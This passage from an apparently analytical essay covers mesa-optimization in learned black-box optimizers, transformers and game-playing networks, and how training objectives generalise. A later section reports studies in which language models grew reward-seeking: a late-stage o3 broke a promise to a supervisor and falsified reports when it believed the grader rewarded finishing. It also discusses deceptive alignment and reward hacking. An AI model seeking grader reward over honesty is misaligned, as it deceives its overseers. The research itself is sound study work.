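Here g is the gradient, α_j is a learning rate and β_j sets how slowly the accumulated velocity v_j fades. This is the textbook momentum rule, and in some networks the main β exactly matched the best hand-tuned setting. The plots also flattened for large gradients, which amounts to soft clipping. On two tasks, linear regression and image classification, the memory drifted along a set path even without input, and the learning rate changed along that path, so the drift acted as a learning-rate schedule. Like standard methods, the networks also lowered their learning rate after a series of large gradients,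 but they did so in a new way, by moving their memory into a region where the plotted line is shallower.

This is stronger evidence than a match in outputs, because shifting the memory along the momentum direction shifts the update just as the theory predicts. However, the memory holds a velocity, not a score for competing options. The network receives only the gradient of the loss, not its value, and none of the mechanisms compares one possible step with another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the mechanisms work together. The mechanisms they found look like a set of well-tuned reactions that reduce the loss when applied repeatedly. A trained optimizer can therefore outperform hand-designed ones without any visible internal search.

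*Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Lange, Schaul and colleagues, 2022) is the closest comparable study of black-box optimization. An evolution strategy keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the search space, draws a population of candidate points from it, evaluates them, and moves the distribution toward the better ones. In the learned version, a network with fewer than 500 parameters sets each candidate's weight in that move. Its inputs for each candidate are the standardized value, the rank within the population, and a flag for whether the value beats the best so far. After training on a few standard test functions of at most ten dimensions, the learned strategy optimized neural networks with thousands of parameters.

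They then replaced parts of the network with fixed rules. Fixing the learning rates made little difference, but giving equal weight to the best half of the candidates hurt performance. When they plotted the learned weights against rank, a short formula fitted them well:

w_j = softmax(20 × [1 − sigmoid(β(rank_j/N − 0.5))]), with β ≈ 12.5

N is the population size, and rank 1 is the best candidate. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a large population, a candidate a quarter of the way down the ranking gets a little under half the weight of the best, and a candidate in the middle gets almost none. An evolution strategy that used this formula instead of the network performed about as well on simulated robot control.

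The formula accounts for most of what the network contributes, and it is not an internal search. A random number generator proposes the candidates, the target function f scores them, and the network turns the scores into weights. The designers supplied the best-so-far flag as an input, so its presence is not evidence of what training produces. The architecture also left the network little else to learn. The part that weighs candidates never receives their locations, so it could not have learned a surrogate model of f. The recurrent networks of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues receive both locations and values, and might have learned something quite different. *Task-free Adaptive Meta Black-box Optimization* (2026) describes a later evolutionary optimizer whose attention weights visibly favor high-value candidates, but there too the designers had assigned selection to the attention layers in advance.

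### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers can learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they do this by running gradient descent on the examples during a single forward pass. The paper first constructs weights that make a simplified transformer do so.

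The input contains N example pairs (x_i, y_i) from an unknown linear function, followed by a test input x. A linear model with weights W predicts Wx, and its error on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

One step of gradient descent from W = 0, with step size η, gives W = (η/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ. The model's prediction for the test input is then

Wx = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

An attention layer computes a key k_i and a value v_i from each example, and a query q from the test input. (This query is an internal vector, unrelated to an optimizer's query to f.) In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax of standard transformers, the output is

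Σ v_i (k_i · q)

If the layer's weights make the key x_i, the query x and the value (η/N)y_i, the two sums are identical. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = 2x. With step size 0.2 and test input 3, gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1 and predicts 3. Attention computes 0.1 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there from 0, and further layers can take further steps.

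Training finds this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random ten-dimensional problems with ten examples each. The trained layer had the same loss as one well-tuned gradient step and made almost the same predictions, including on inputs of a different scale. Blending its weights with the hand-constructed ones did not change the loss.

That layer had been trained explicitly to solve regressions. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed this prompt by training transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest task each element was a fixed linear transformation of the one before, plus noise, and every sequence had a new random transformation, so memorizing one was no use. The proposed internal objective is the squared error of a linear model Φ on the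 sequence so far:

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φs_{t′}‖², summed over the steps t′ before t

A single trained linear layer again carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a six-layer version, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. Probes recovered the next element more accurately at each successive layer, as expected if the layers improve an internal model step by step. They also recovered a rescaled version of the input that makes gradient descent converge faster.

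Standard transformers with softmax attention behaved similarly. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as the error of the proposed algorithm run for seven steps. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to copy the transformer, which makes the match more convincing.

The theory also explains a mistake the transformers made on regression tasks. In training, they had learned to treat every two neighboring elements as an example of the rule to be fitted. When they received separate regression pairs in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, they also fitted the meaningless link from y₁ to x₂, and their error rose before it fell. A least-squares program that used the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve. The transformers were still using the internal objective that had worked in training, although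 it was partly wrong for the new task.

Later theory supports the simplest case. The title result of *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) applies to one layer of linear attention. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a related proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best solution is a gradient step corrected for the shape of the data. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the account from fitting lines to classification.

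The same 2026 paper cites a 2024 finding that counts against full equivalence. Adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to cause errors, transferred poorly between transformers and classical learning algorithms, and even between transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. If two systems ran the same algorithm, an input that caused errors in one should usually cause errors in the other. The systems may therefore compute differently even though they agree on ordinary inputs. The case for equivalence is strongest for the single linear layer, where the whole mechanism is visible in the weights. For deep softmax transformers, it rests mostly on matching and decoding. Von Oswald and colleagues call their system a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization.

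Even the single layer represents the objective only indirectly. No activation holds the value of L or the matrix W, and the layer computes only the effect of a gradient step on its prediction. This can still reasonably be called optimization, since each step reduces a definite error. But that error measures how well a model fits data already received, not any outcome in the world. In a black-box optimizer, such a process could supply the surrogate, but something else would have to provide the criterion for choosing the next query.

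In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave data from simple formulas to TabPFN, a table-predicting network from Prior Labs that people use as a surrogate, and probed its layers. With data from z = a·b + c, they could read the product a·b from the middle layers and the answer z from layer five, a few layers before z appeared in the network's own output format.

Gupta and colleagues had less success finding the coefficients of a linear formula. A probe failed when they fitted TabPFN to many datasets separately and pooled the activations. It succeeded when they merged the datasets into one table, with an extra column that identified the coefficients. They suspect that the successful probe detected which dataset a row came from instead of reading the coefficients. Probes on a learned optimizer could easily have a similar problem, so they would need to work on functions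 they were not trained on. Gupta and colleagues did not intervene on any of the quantities they probed.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers have come closest to showing a search over options in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before every move. It learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in search or model of the game.

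A recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban seemed to plan, because its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first image ten times before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) then found a representation of the network's plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute.

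Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the level. Many channels each stand for a direction of movement, and a high number on a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network's weights extend path segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a segment and erase it so another route can replace it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the network keeps the stronger one.

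To test this account, they erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step, which lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. They also tested the account by editing the path channels to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take. Over a dataset of 10,000 moves, this succeeded 88.1% of the time when they edited the box and agent channels together.

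The study also shows how decoding can mislead. Edits based on earlier researchers' probes for the agent's movement succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the agent channels themselves. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. For box movement, the gap was much smaller, at 82.5% compared with 86.3%.

Researchers tested the competition between routes in a level with two equally good paths. Normally, the slightly stronger path soon shut off the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two directions. In another test, they used the way the network compares paths to make it take the longer of two. These interventions provide the strongest grade of evidence because changing the candidates changed the choice as predicted.

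It is less certain what objective the network represents. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path's activation works much like a value, since it spreads from targets and obstacles and determines which path the network chooses. They conclude that an agentic mesa-optimizer now exists, and contrast it with transformers that only fit regressions. But the activations do not reflect a path's length at all, even though training deducted 0.1 reward for every step. The network tends to take short paths because they connect first, so this part of what training rewarded is reflected in the timing of the search and not in the activation strengths. I would be cautious about calling activation strength an explicitly represented objective under the 2019 definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but it is a much better candidate than anything found in a learned optimizer.

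The evidence from chess is more mixed. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, combines a network with a tree search that programmers wrote, but the network can also choose moves alone in a single pass. The network was trained to predict what share of the tree search went to each move, so it learned from an explicit search, although nobody built look-ahead into the network itself.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a chess network on puzzles with a single winning line. The researchers ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered run into the real run. Copying had an unusually large effect on the odds the network gave the correct first move when the square was one where a later move of the winning line would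 land. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

But the look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, since a probe could predict the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But the late layers shifted toward safer moves, and 87.3% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice.

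When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must do more than remove the late override.

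The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the network's move. Someone who found this evaluation inside the network and assumed that it governed play would have mispredicted the network's moves in these puzzles. A learned optimizer could likewise encode an acquisition score that another learned rule overrides.

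### The missing experiment on a black-box optimizer

A brief search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that examines whether a network trained for black-box optimization internally encodes a surrogate, best-so-far value or acquisition score. In the nearest recent work, *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026) ask "what does a learned optimizer actually use?" They trained an optimizer on random trials, using only the settings tried and their scores, and compared it with 12 others on 15 control problems. They then ablated the trained model and found that the amount of history it needs depends on the task and is not fixed by the architecture. The ablations show which inputs matter, but not what the network computes from them.

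The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. The recurrent networks of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues are small, and they were trained on functions drawn from a known Gaussian process. An experimenter can therefore calculate the correct prediction and uncertainty at every point after every query, and compare them with what the network encodes.

The experimenter would start with histories on which expected improvement, an upper confidence bound and a simple rule such as "stay near the best point" recommend different queries, and see which the network follows. The experimenter would then use probes to test whether the network represents the predicted value and uncertainty at a fixed set of untried points, the best value so far, and the scores of candidates it did not choose. The probes would need testing on new functions and against an untrained network given the same history. The scores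 of rejected candidates matter most, because a network that mapped the history directly to a query would not need to compute them.

Changing the network's internal record of the best result so far could then test which criterion it uses. In the earlier drug example, A was equally likely to score 69 or 73, B was equally likely to score 50 or 80, and the best result so far was 70, so B had the higher expected improvement. If the experimenter changed the record to 60 and left everything else alone, the expected improvements would become 11 for A and 10 for B, and a network that used expected improvement should switch to A. A network that followed an upper confidence bound would not switch, because that rule ignores the best result so far. A change of the same size in a random direction would be a control.

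A second intervention would be to raise the encoded score of one rejected candidate and check whether the network then queries that point. If it did so reliably across many functions and candidates, the network would be comparing options by an internal score, as the 2019 definition requires. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have no such scores, store them in a form that linear probes miss, or spread the comparison over several queries.

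## Which objective a trained optimizer pursues

Nobody has yet found the criterion by which a learned black-box optimizer chooses its queries, but its training already narrows down what the criterion could be. In the search for the best drug formulation, people could mean three different things by the optimizer's objective. One is the target function f, which gives the efficacy of each formulation. It belongs to a single problem, and the next problem brings a different f. Another is the base objective, a score for whole runs, averaged over the training functions:

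J(θ) = E_f[U(history)]

U assigns a number to a finished run, such as the total of the values found. Training used J to select the weights, and nothing computes J once training ends. The network may also have an internal criterion, u_θ(x, history), which would score each candidate for the next query.

Even a network that pursued its base objective perfectly would need a criterion that looks unlike f. Suppose again that the best formulation so far scores 70, that A is equally likely to score 69 or 73, and that B is equally likely to score 50 or 80. Assume exact measurements, no other available formulations, and an optimizer that may repeat a formulation. The table gives the average score an ideal optimizer would reach if it queried A or B next and chose optimally after that.

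| Score U | Queries left | A next | B next | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value found | 1 | 71.5 | 75 | B |
| Total of the remaining values | 1 | 71 | 65 | A |
| Total of the remaining values | 2 | 142.5 | 140.5 | A |
| Total of the remaining values | 3 | 214 | 216.25 | B |

If U is the total, B is a poor last query because its average is lower. With three queries left, B is the better choice, because if it returns 80, the optimizer can query it twice more. So a network that passes over the candidate with the highest predicted value may still be pursuing the right objective, since the right criterion for choosing a query depends on both U and the number of queries left.

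### Scores that select the same network

Many different choices of U favor the same weights. Multiplying U by a positive constant changes nothing, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on f, because the network cannot affect that amount. For a run of T queries,

cumulative regret = T × max f − (f(x_1) + … + f(x_T))

The first term does not depend on what the network does, so maximizing the total is equivalent to minimizing cumulative regret. The same queries are always best under both objectives, so no experiment could show which one a network pursues.

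Multiplying U by an amount that varies with f can change what the network learns, because functions with a larger multiplier count for more in the average. The network does not know at the start of a run which function it faces, so training would favor early queries that suit the functions with more weight.

Other scores agree with U only on the training functions. Suppose these functions come from a Gaussian process with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second score counts every value above 10 as 10. Almost no training function reaches 10, so training cannot distinguish the two scores. On efficacies from 0 to 100 they would differ greatly, because 20 and 80 both count as 10 under the capped score.

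The network's construction can produce something close to this cap. *Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization* (TV, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) explains that the usual activation functions flatten out for large inputs, so a network may barely distinguish one large value from another. The paper therefore rescales each value before the network receives it, subtracting the mean of the values so far and dividing by roughly their standard deviation. In choosing how to rescale, the designers decide which differences in f should matter.

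Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed testing this kind of ambiguity directly by training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then moving it to environments where those objectives lead to different behavior. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related question. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features strongly influenced how goals generalised. A purely numerical optimizer receives little besides locations and values, so most of the ambiguity is in how it combines the values.

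### What counts as a good run

The choice of U is a matter of outer alignment because it determines what training rewards. Which criterion the network itself uses is a later question. Comparing two runs of four queries each shows how much the choice of U matters.

| Score U | Run with values 3, 3, 3, 3 | Run with values 1, 2, 0, 4 | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the values | 12 | 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
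| Best value found | 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 0, 4 |
| Sum of improvements after the first query | 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 0, 4 |
| Best value so far, summed over queries 2 to 4 | 9 | 8 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

A drug researcher wants the best value found, since a failed formulation uses up only one trial. A doctor who tries treatments on successive patients has good reason to care about the total benefit across all of them. A network trained for the doctor's purpose could pursue its base objective faithfully and still be unsuitable for the researcher's.

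Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users often want the best value found, and they treat the total of all values found as a proxy for it. They trained networks on several scores and compared them all by the best value found. In a one-dimensional example, the network trained on the total tended to explore less than the other optimizers and often missed the global optimum. The networks trained on improvements also did better than the one trained on the total, both on new functions from the training distribution and on four standard benchmarks.

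The natural explanation is that the network trained on the total learned to do what the total rewards. But training may also have failed to find the best network for that score. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing in the total explicitly encourages exploration, which can make it hard to optimize. Comparing the networks by their totals would separate the two explanations, which comparing them by best value can't do. If the networks trained on improvements also had higher totals, then training on the total had not found the best network for the total, and the choice of U would not be the whole problem.

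The improvement score had two versions. Observed improvement adds up the amounts by which each result beats the best result before it. The other version adds up the expected improvement of each query, which the experimenters could calculate exactly from the Gaussian process that generated the functions. With exact measurements, the two versions have the same average for any network from the second query on, because the expected improvement at a point is defined as the average observed improvement there over all the functions consistent with a given history. Training therefore estimates one base objective in two ways.

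The results only partly fit this. On the benchmarks, the two networks had similar curves. In the one-dimensional example, however, the network trained on expected improvement behaved most like the Bayesian optimizer Spearmint, while the one trained on observed improvement kept exploring late in the run. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that two training runs with the same base objective can produce optimizers that behave differently.

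### The first query and the value of speed

Improvements after the first query add up to a simple difference:

sum of improvements = best value found − f(x_1)

If the first query adds nothing to the score, a network can raise its score by starting with a low value. A run with values 0, 2, 3, 3 scores 3, the same as a run with values 1, 2, 0, 4, even though its best value is 3 rather than 4. Chen and colleagues' formula starts its sum at the first query but doesn't define improvement for that query, which has no earlier result to beat.

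In their experiments the omission probably did no harm. The network produces its first query from dummy inputs, so it starts every run at the same point. A Gaussian process with the same mean everywhere has no point where low values are more likely, so the average first value is the same for every network, and the score amounts to the best value found minus a constant. If the training functions had a predictably poor region, such as dosages near zero, a network could learn to start there. Measuring the first improvement from a fixed baseline would remove the incentive to do so. TV and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the first query at random.

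They argue for a score based on regret, because it resembles the way people judge an optimizer. Training minimizes

Σ γ^(−t) × (max f − best value up to query t), summed over queries t = 2 to T

where γ is between 0 and 1, so later queries count for more. They report that a network trained this way found better values than one trained on observed improvement, in two and six dimensions with few queries.

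The known maximum is a constant for each function, so it drops out when training compares one network with another, although TV and colleagues say that it guides the learning. The more important change is that the score counts the best value so far at every step, which rewards finding a good value early. If γ is 1, the steady run 3, 3, 3, 3 scores better than the run that ends at 4, for the reason given in the last row of the table. The order reverses only when γ falls below about 0.62. A designer who cared only about the final best value would have to choose the weights carefully, even with a loss that has "regret" in its name.

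In the improvement score as TV and colleagues write it, the same weights have the odd effect of rewarding an improvement more the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, an improvement of 3 earns about 3.7 points at the second query and 4.6 at the fourth. A network that could already predict where a good point was would therefore score higher by querying it late in the run, whereas delay never helps under the regret score.

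### A target in the input

U describes how a run's values combine into a score, but the values come from f, which is new to the network. The target could be in the weights or in the input, and Hubinger and colleagues named the possibilities in a 2019 paper. In internal alignment, training writes the objective into the weights. In corrigible alignment, the weights hold only a pointer to the objective, which the system identifies from its input. ("Corrigible" here does not imply that the system accepts human correction.) In deceptive alignment, the system infers what training rewards and pursues it only to get through training, which requires some knowledge of the training process.

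Hubinger suggested an experiment, called "reward side-channels", to distinguish a stored objective from a pointer. The experimenter trains an agent by reinforcement learning and includes the previous step's reward in its observations. The agent needs memory to track rewards over many steps. At test time, the experimenter changes the observed reward and measures how well the agent does by both the original reward and the altered one. If the agent's weights store the objective, it should either keep pursuing the original reward or do badly by both. If the agent has a pointer to the observed reward, it should succeed by the altered reward and fail by the original. Hubinger proposed comparing this agent with one that never observes its reward and one that observes in advance what each available action would earn.

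The experiment is interesting for an agent that could have learned to pursue either the reward signal or something that accompanied it. In a maze, for example, an agent might learn to follow the reward signal, or to walk toward cheese because cheese always brought reward. RL², the recurrent agent that receives its last reward as an input, could learn either objective in mazes because it can see its surroundings. The networks of Chen and colleagues have almost no such alternative to learn.

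Suppose a network trained on the total of its T observed values ignored those values when choosing its queries. It would then make the same queries for every function. If the training functions come from a Gaussian process with mean m everywhere, each query has average value m, so the average total is Tm, the same as for random guessing. Any advantage over random guessing must therefore come from using the observed values.

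The argument is a little weaker for a network trained on the best value found. A fixed list of well-spread points will usually include a fairly good one, so a network could get some reward without using the values it observes. But it still needs those values to locate a peak and concentrate its later queries nearby.

So the location of the target has to come from the input. The weights hold what stays constant across the training functions, including the direction (a higher value is better), assumptions about smoothness, and the balance between exploring and exploiting for the trained horizon. Training also stores in the weights any trade-off that the input does not mention. TV and colleagues trained a version of their network to respect constraints on the permitted queries, with the loss

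regret + λ × penalties for violations

The network receives the values and the penalties but not λ, so the weight it gives to violations can come only from training. A user who wanted to increase that weight could not easily do so by multiplying the penalties by ten, because the network receives them in rescaled form and the rescaling would largely undo the change.

Designers can move more of the objective into the input, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the remaining budget and Song and colleagues did with the regret label. If a user gave Song and colleagues' imitator a high-regret label instead of a low-regret one, the same weights should produce a poor search. For that network, even the goal of finding higher values is set partly by the input and not fixed in the weights.

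### What happens when the readings are wrong

Changing the values that a learned optimizer observes amounts to running Hubinger's experiment on it. Three cases are simple enough to work through on paper.

In the first case, a wiring fault reverses the sign of every measurement, so the network receives −f(x) instead of f(x). It will then search for the least effective formulation, and the better it is at optimizing, the worse the result will be. If the training functions came from a Gaussian process with mean zero, −f is exactly as likely as f, so the history looks like any other. A network that averages a total of 20 on its training functions will also average 20 in the reversed readings, and therefore −20 in the quantity the researcher cares about.

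Suppose the instrument breaks and returns the same number for every query. The network then has nothing to optimize, but it will still propose fifty queries, and their order will depend only on its weights and that constant. With the rescaling of TV and colleagues, constant readings of 5 and 500 both become zeros, so the order would depend only on the weights. One might expect a network trained on improvements to keep trying new points and one trained on the total to settle near one point. This test would be an easy way to see the search patterns that training produced, separately from any response to results.

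A partial fault is more realistic. Suppose an optical test reads 95 for every cloudy sample, whatever its efficacy, while the best clear formulation scores 80. Once the network has found a few cloudy samples, it will tend to concentrate its queries around them. It receives r(x) = f(x) + c(x), where c is the error, and searches for the peak of r. Its history is the same as if r were the true target function, so it cannot detect the fault from that history unless r has a shape that no plausible target function would have. Side information might help the network recognize a faulty reading, but it can also be misleading.

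In each case the network pursues the reading, not the quantity the reading is supposed to measure. The two were identical during training, so a base objective defined on f would have selected the same weights as one defined on the readings. In use, the network pursues the readings because it receives nothing else. I don't think this is much evidence of a defect specific to learned optimizers, since a hand-written Bayesian optimizer would make the same mistake for the same reason. It does mean that good performance on thousands of functions is no assurance that the optimizer will pursue what the user cares about when the measurement is bad.

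### Varied training and the pursuit of the score

Large language models, by contrast, receive a description of the task, know a good deal about how developers train them, and can often do what a user wants without considering how anyone will score it. Whether training leads them to pursue the task or the score is therefore an open empirical question, and researchers made progress on it in 2026.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), published in July by researchers from the evaluation company Apollo Research and from OpenAI, is in effect a side-channel experiment on language models. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on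 invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 4,600 documents for each claim. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

Telling the model about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style often inferred that users like it too, and adopted the style for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy to believe the reverse. The measure is

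rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when users prefer A

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that habits already near 0% or 100% could still register a change.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether they could use the measure to tell which was which. They mostly could, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

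The method was then applied to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. At each stage, 36 copies were trained, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

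A second experiment tested behavior with higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of the o3 run | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
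| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late model's honesty depended mostly on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues found that two models shifted further toward the grader's preferred style after others had trained them to exploit flaws in their scoring. The average shift was 86 percentage points for the altered gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 15 for the altered version and 2 for the original.

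They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5's activations against the model's representation of the grader. This changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be.

The o3 results show what more reinforcement learning did within one run. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because following the grader scores well in many different environments. They did not test whether the variety of the training matters, but a small calculation shows why it might. Suppose a model starts with three equally common dispositions: always write loops, always write list comprehensions (a compact alternative), and write whichever the grader prefers. Suppose also that the model can tell what the grader prefers, and that each round of training reweights the dispositions in proportion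 to the reward they earn. If the grader always prefers loops, the comprehension habit disappears after one round, while the loop habit and grader-following each keep a share of 1/2 from then on. If the grader prefers loops on half the tasks and comprehensions on the other half, each fixed habit earns half the reward that grader-following does, and the share of grader-following rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5 over three rounds.

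This is an instance of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form reads

change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an equation for reinforcement learning on language models, and its estimates closely matched the changes they measured. A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't target it, as long as it correlates with high reward.

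In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on several training pipelines. The essay *Physics of RL* proposed that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

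The calculation leaves out a fourth disposition, memorizing which style each task rewards. It gets as much reward as following the grader, but requires more memorization as the tasks become more varied. Learned black-box optimizers are the extreme case because every training function is new, so memorization can't help. This is why following the observed values is close to certain for them but only a tendency in language models.

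The strength of this tendency is still in dispute. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, who worked on both the o3 study and the December framework, wrote in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that models now quite consistently become reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The replication was one course project on one model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes a model reward-seeking.

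The comparison with learned optimizers also has a limit. Meinke distinguishes reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would score well, from reward hacking, where it takes unintended actions that score well. The standard example of hacking without seeking is a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles for points, with no concept of a grader. A recurrent optimizer that concentrates its queries around a faulty reading is more like the boat. It uses the reading as information about f and never receives its training score U. If U is regret, the network could not calculate it during a run, because regret depends on the maximum of f, which the network is still searching for.

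## Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

An optimizer may keep querying poor candidates because it pursues something other than f, or because it pursues f but is mistaken about where f is high. For learned optimizers, a well-developed theory supports the second explanation. According to this theory, training builds assumptions about the likely functions into a network, which then searches about as well as those assumptions allow. A bad run may therefore mean only that the network's assumptions no longer fit the function it is searching.

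### How training can produce Bayesian behavior

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains where the assumptions come from. Each meta-training run draws a function f and runs the network on it without identifying it to the network. Some functions produce a given history more often than others, so among all the training runs that begin with that history, the share that comes from each function is its posterior probability P(f | history), the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after those results. A network that does as well as possible on average over those runs must behave as if it had computed the posterior, although nothing in training calculates it.

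What the network learns to do with the posterior depends on the training signal. Suppose an expert who knows f supplies the best query at every step, and training rewards the network for predicting the expert's choice. The best possible predictions are then

P(a | history) = Σ_f P(a | f, history) P(f | history)

where a is a possible next query and P(a | f, history) is the probability that the expert would choose it on f. The formula averages the best action over the possible functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An optimizer that draws its queries from this distribution is doing Thompson sampling. The classifier of Geminiani and Klein, which learns the probability that each candidate is the best one, learns something very close to it.

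Networks that learn from the results of their own queries, such as RL² and the networks of Chen and colleagues, approach a different rule:

a* = argmax_a E[U | history, a]

This is the Bayes-optimal policy, where U is the score for the run. The expectation is over the possible functions, weighted by the posterior, and is calculated as if the optimizer also chooses its later queries optimally.

Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal rule can choose different queries. Suppose one query remains, its value is the score, and f is equally likely to be either of two functions. Points A, B and C have values 3, 0 and 2 on the first function, and 0, 3 and 2 on the second. An expert who knows the function chooses A on the first and B on the second, so Thompson sampling picks each of them half the time and scores 1.5 on average. The Bayes-optimal query is C, which always scores 2, though the expert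 would never choose it.

The distinction affects Conjecture's argument for learned planning, which applied the averaging formula to agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the work of Ortega and colleagues, that formula applies to agents trained on expert actions. The argument still mostly holds, because an agent following the Bayes-optimal rule also compares actions across possible functions, and it considers how the information from each query would help with later ones.

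The theory assumes that training finds the best network and that the new function belongs to the class used in training. Ortega and colleagues call the first "a very strong assumption" and list generalization beyond the training class as an open problem.

### Trained networks compared with exact solutions

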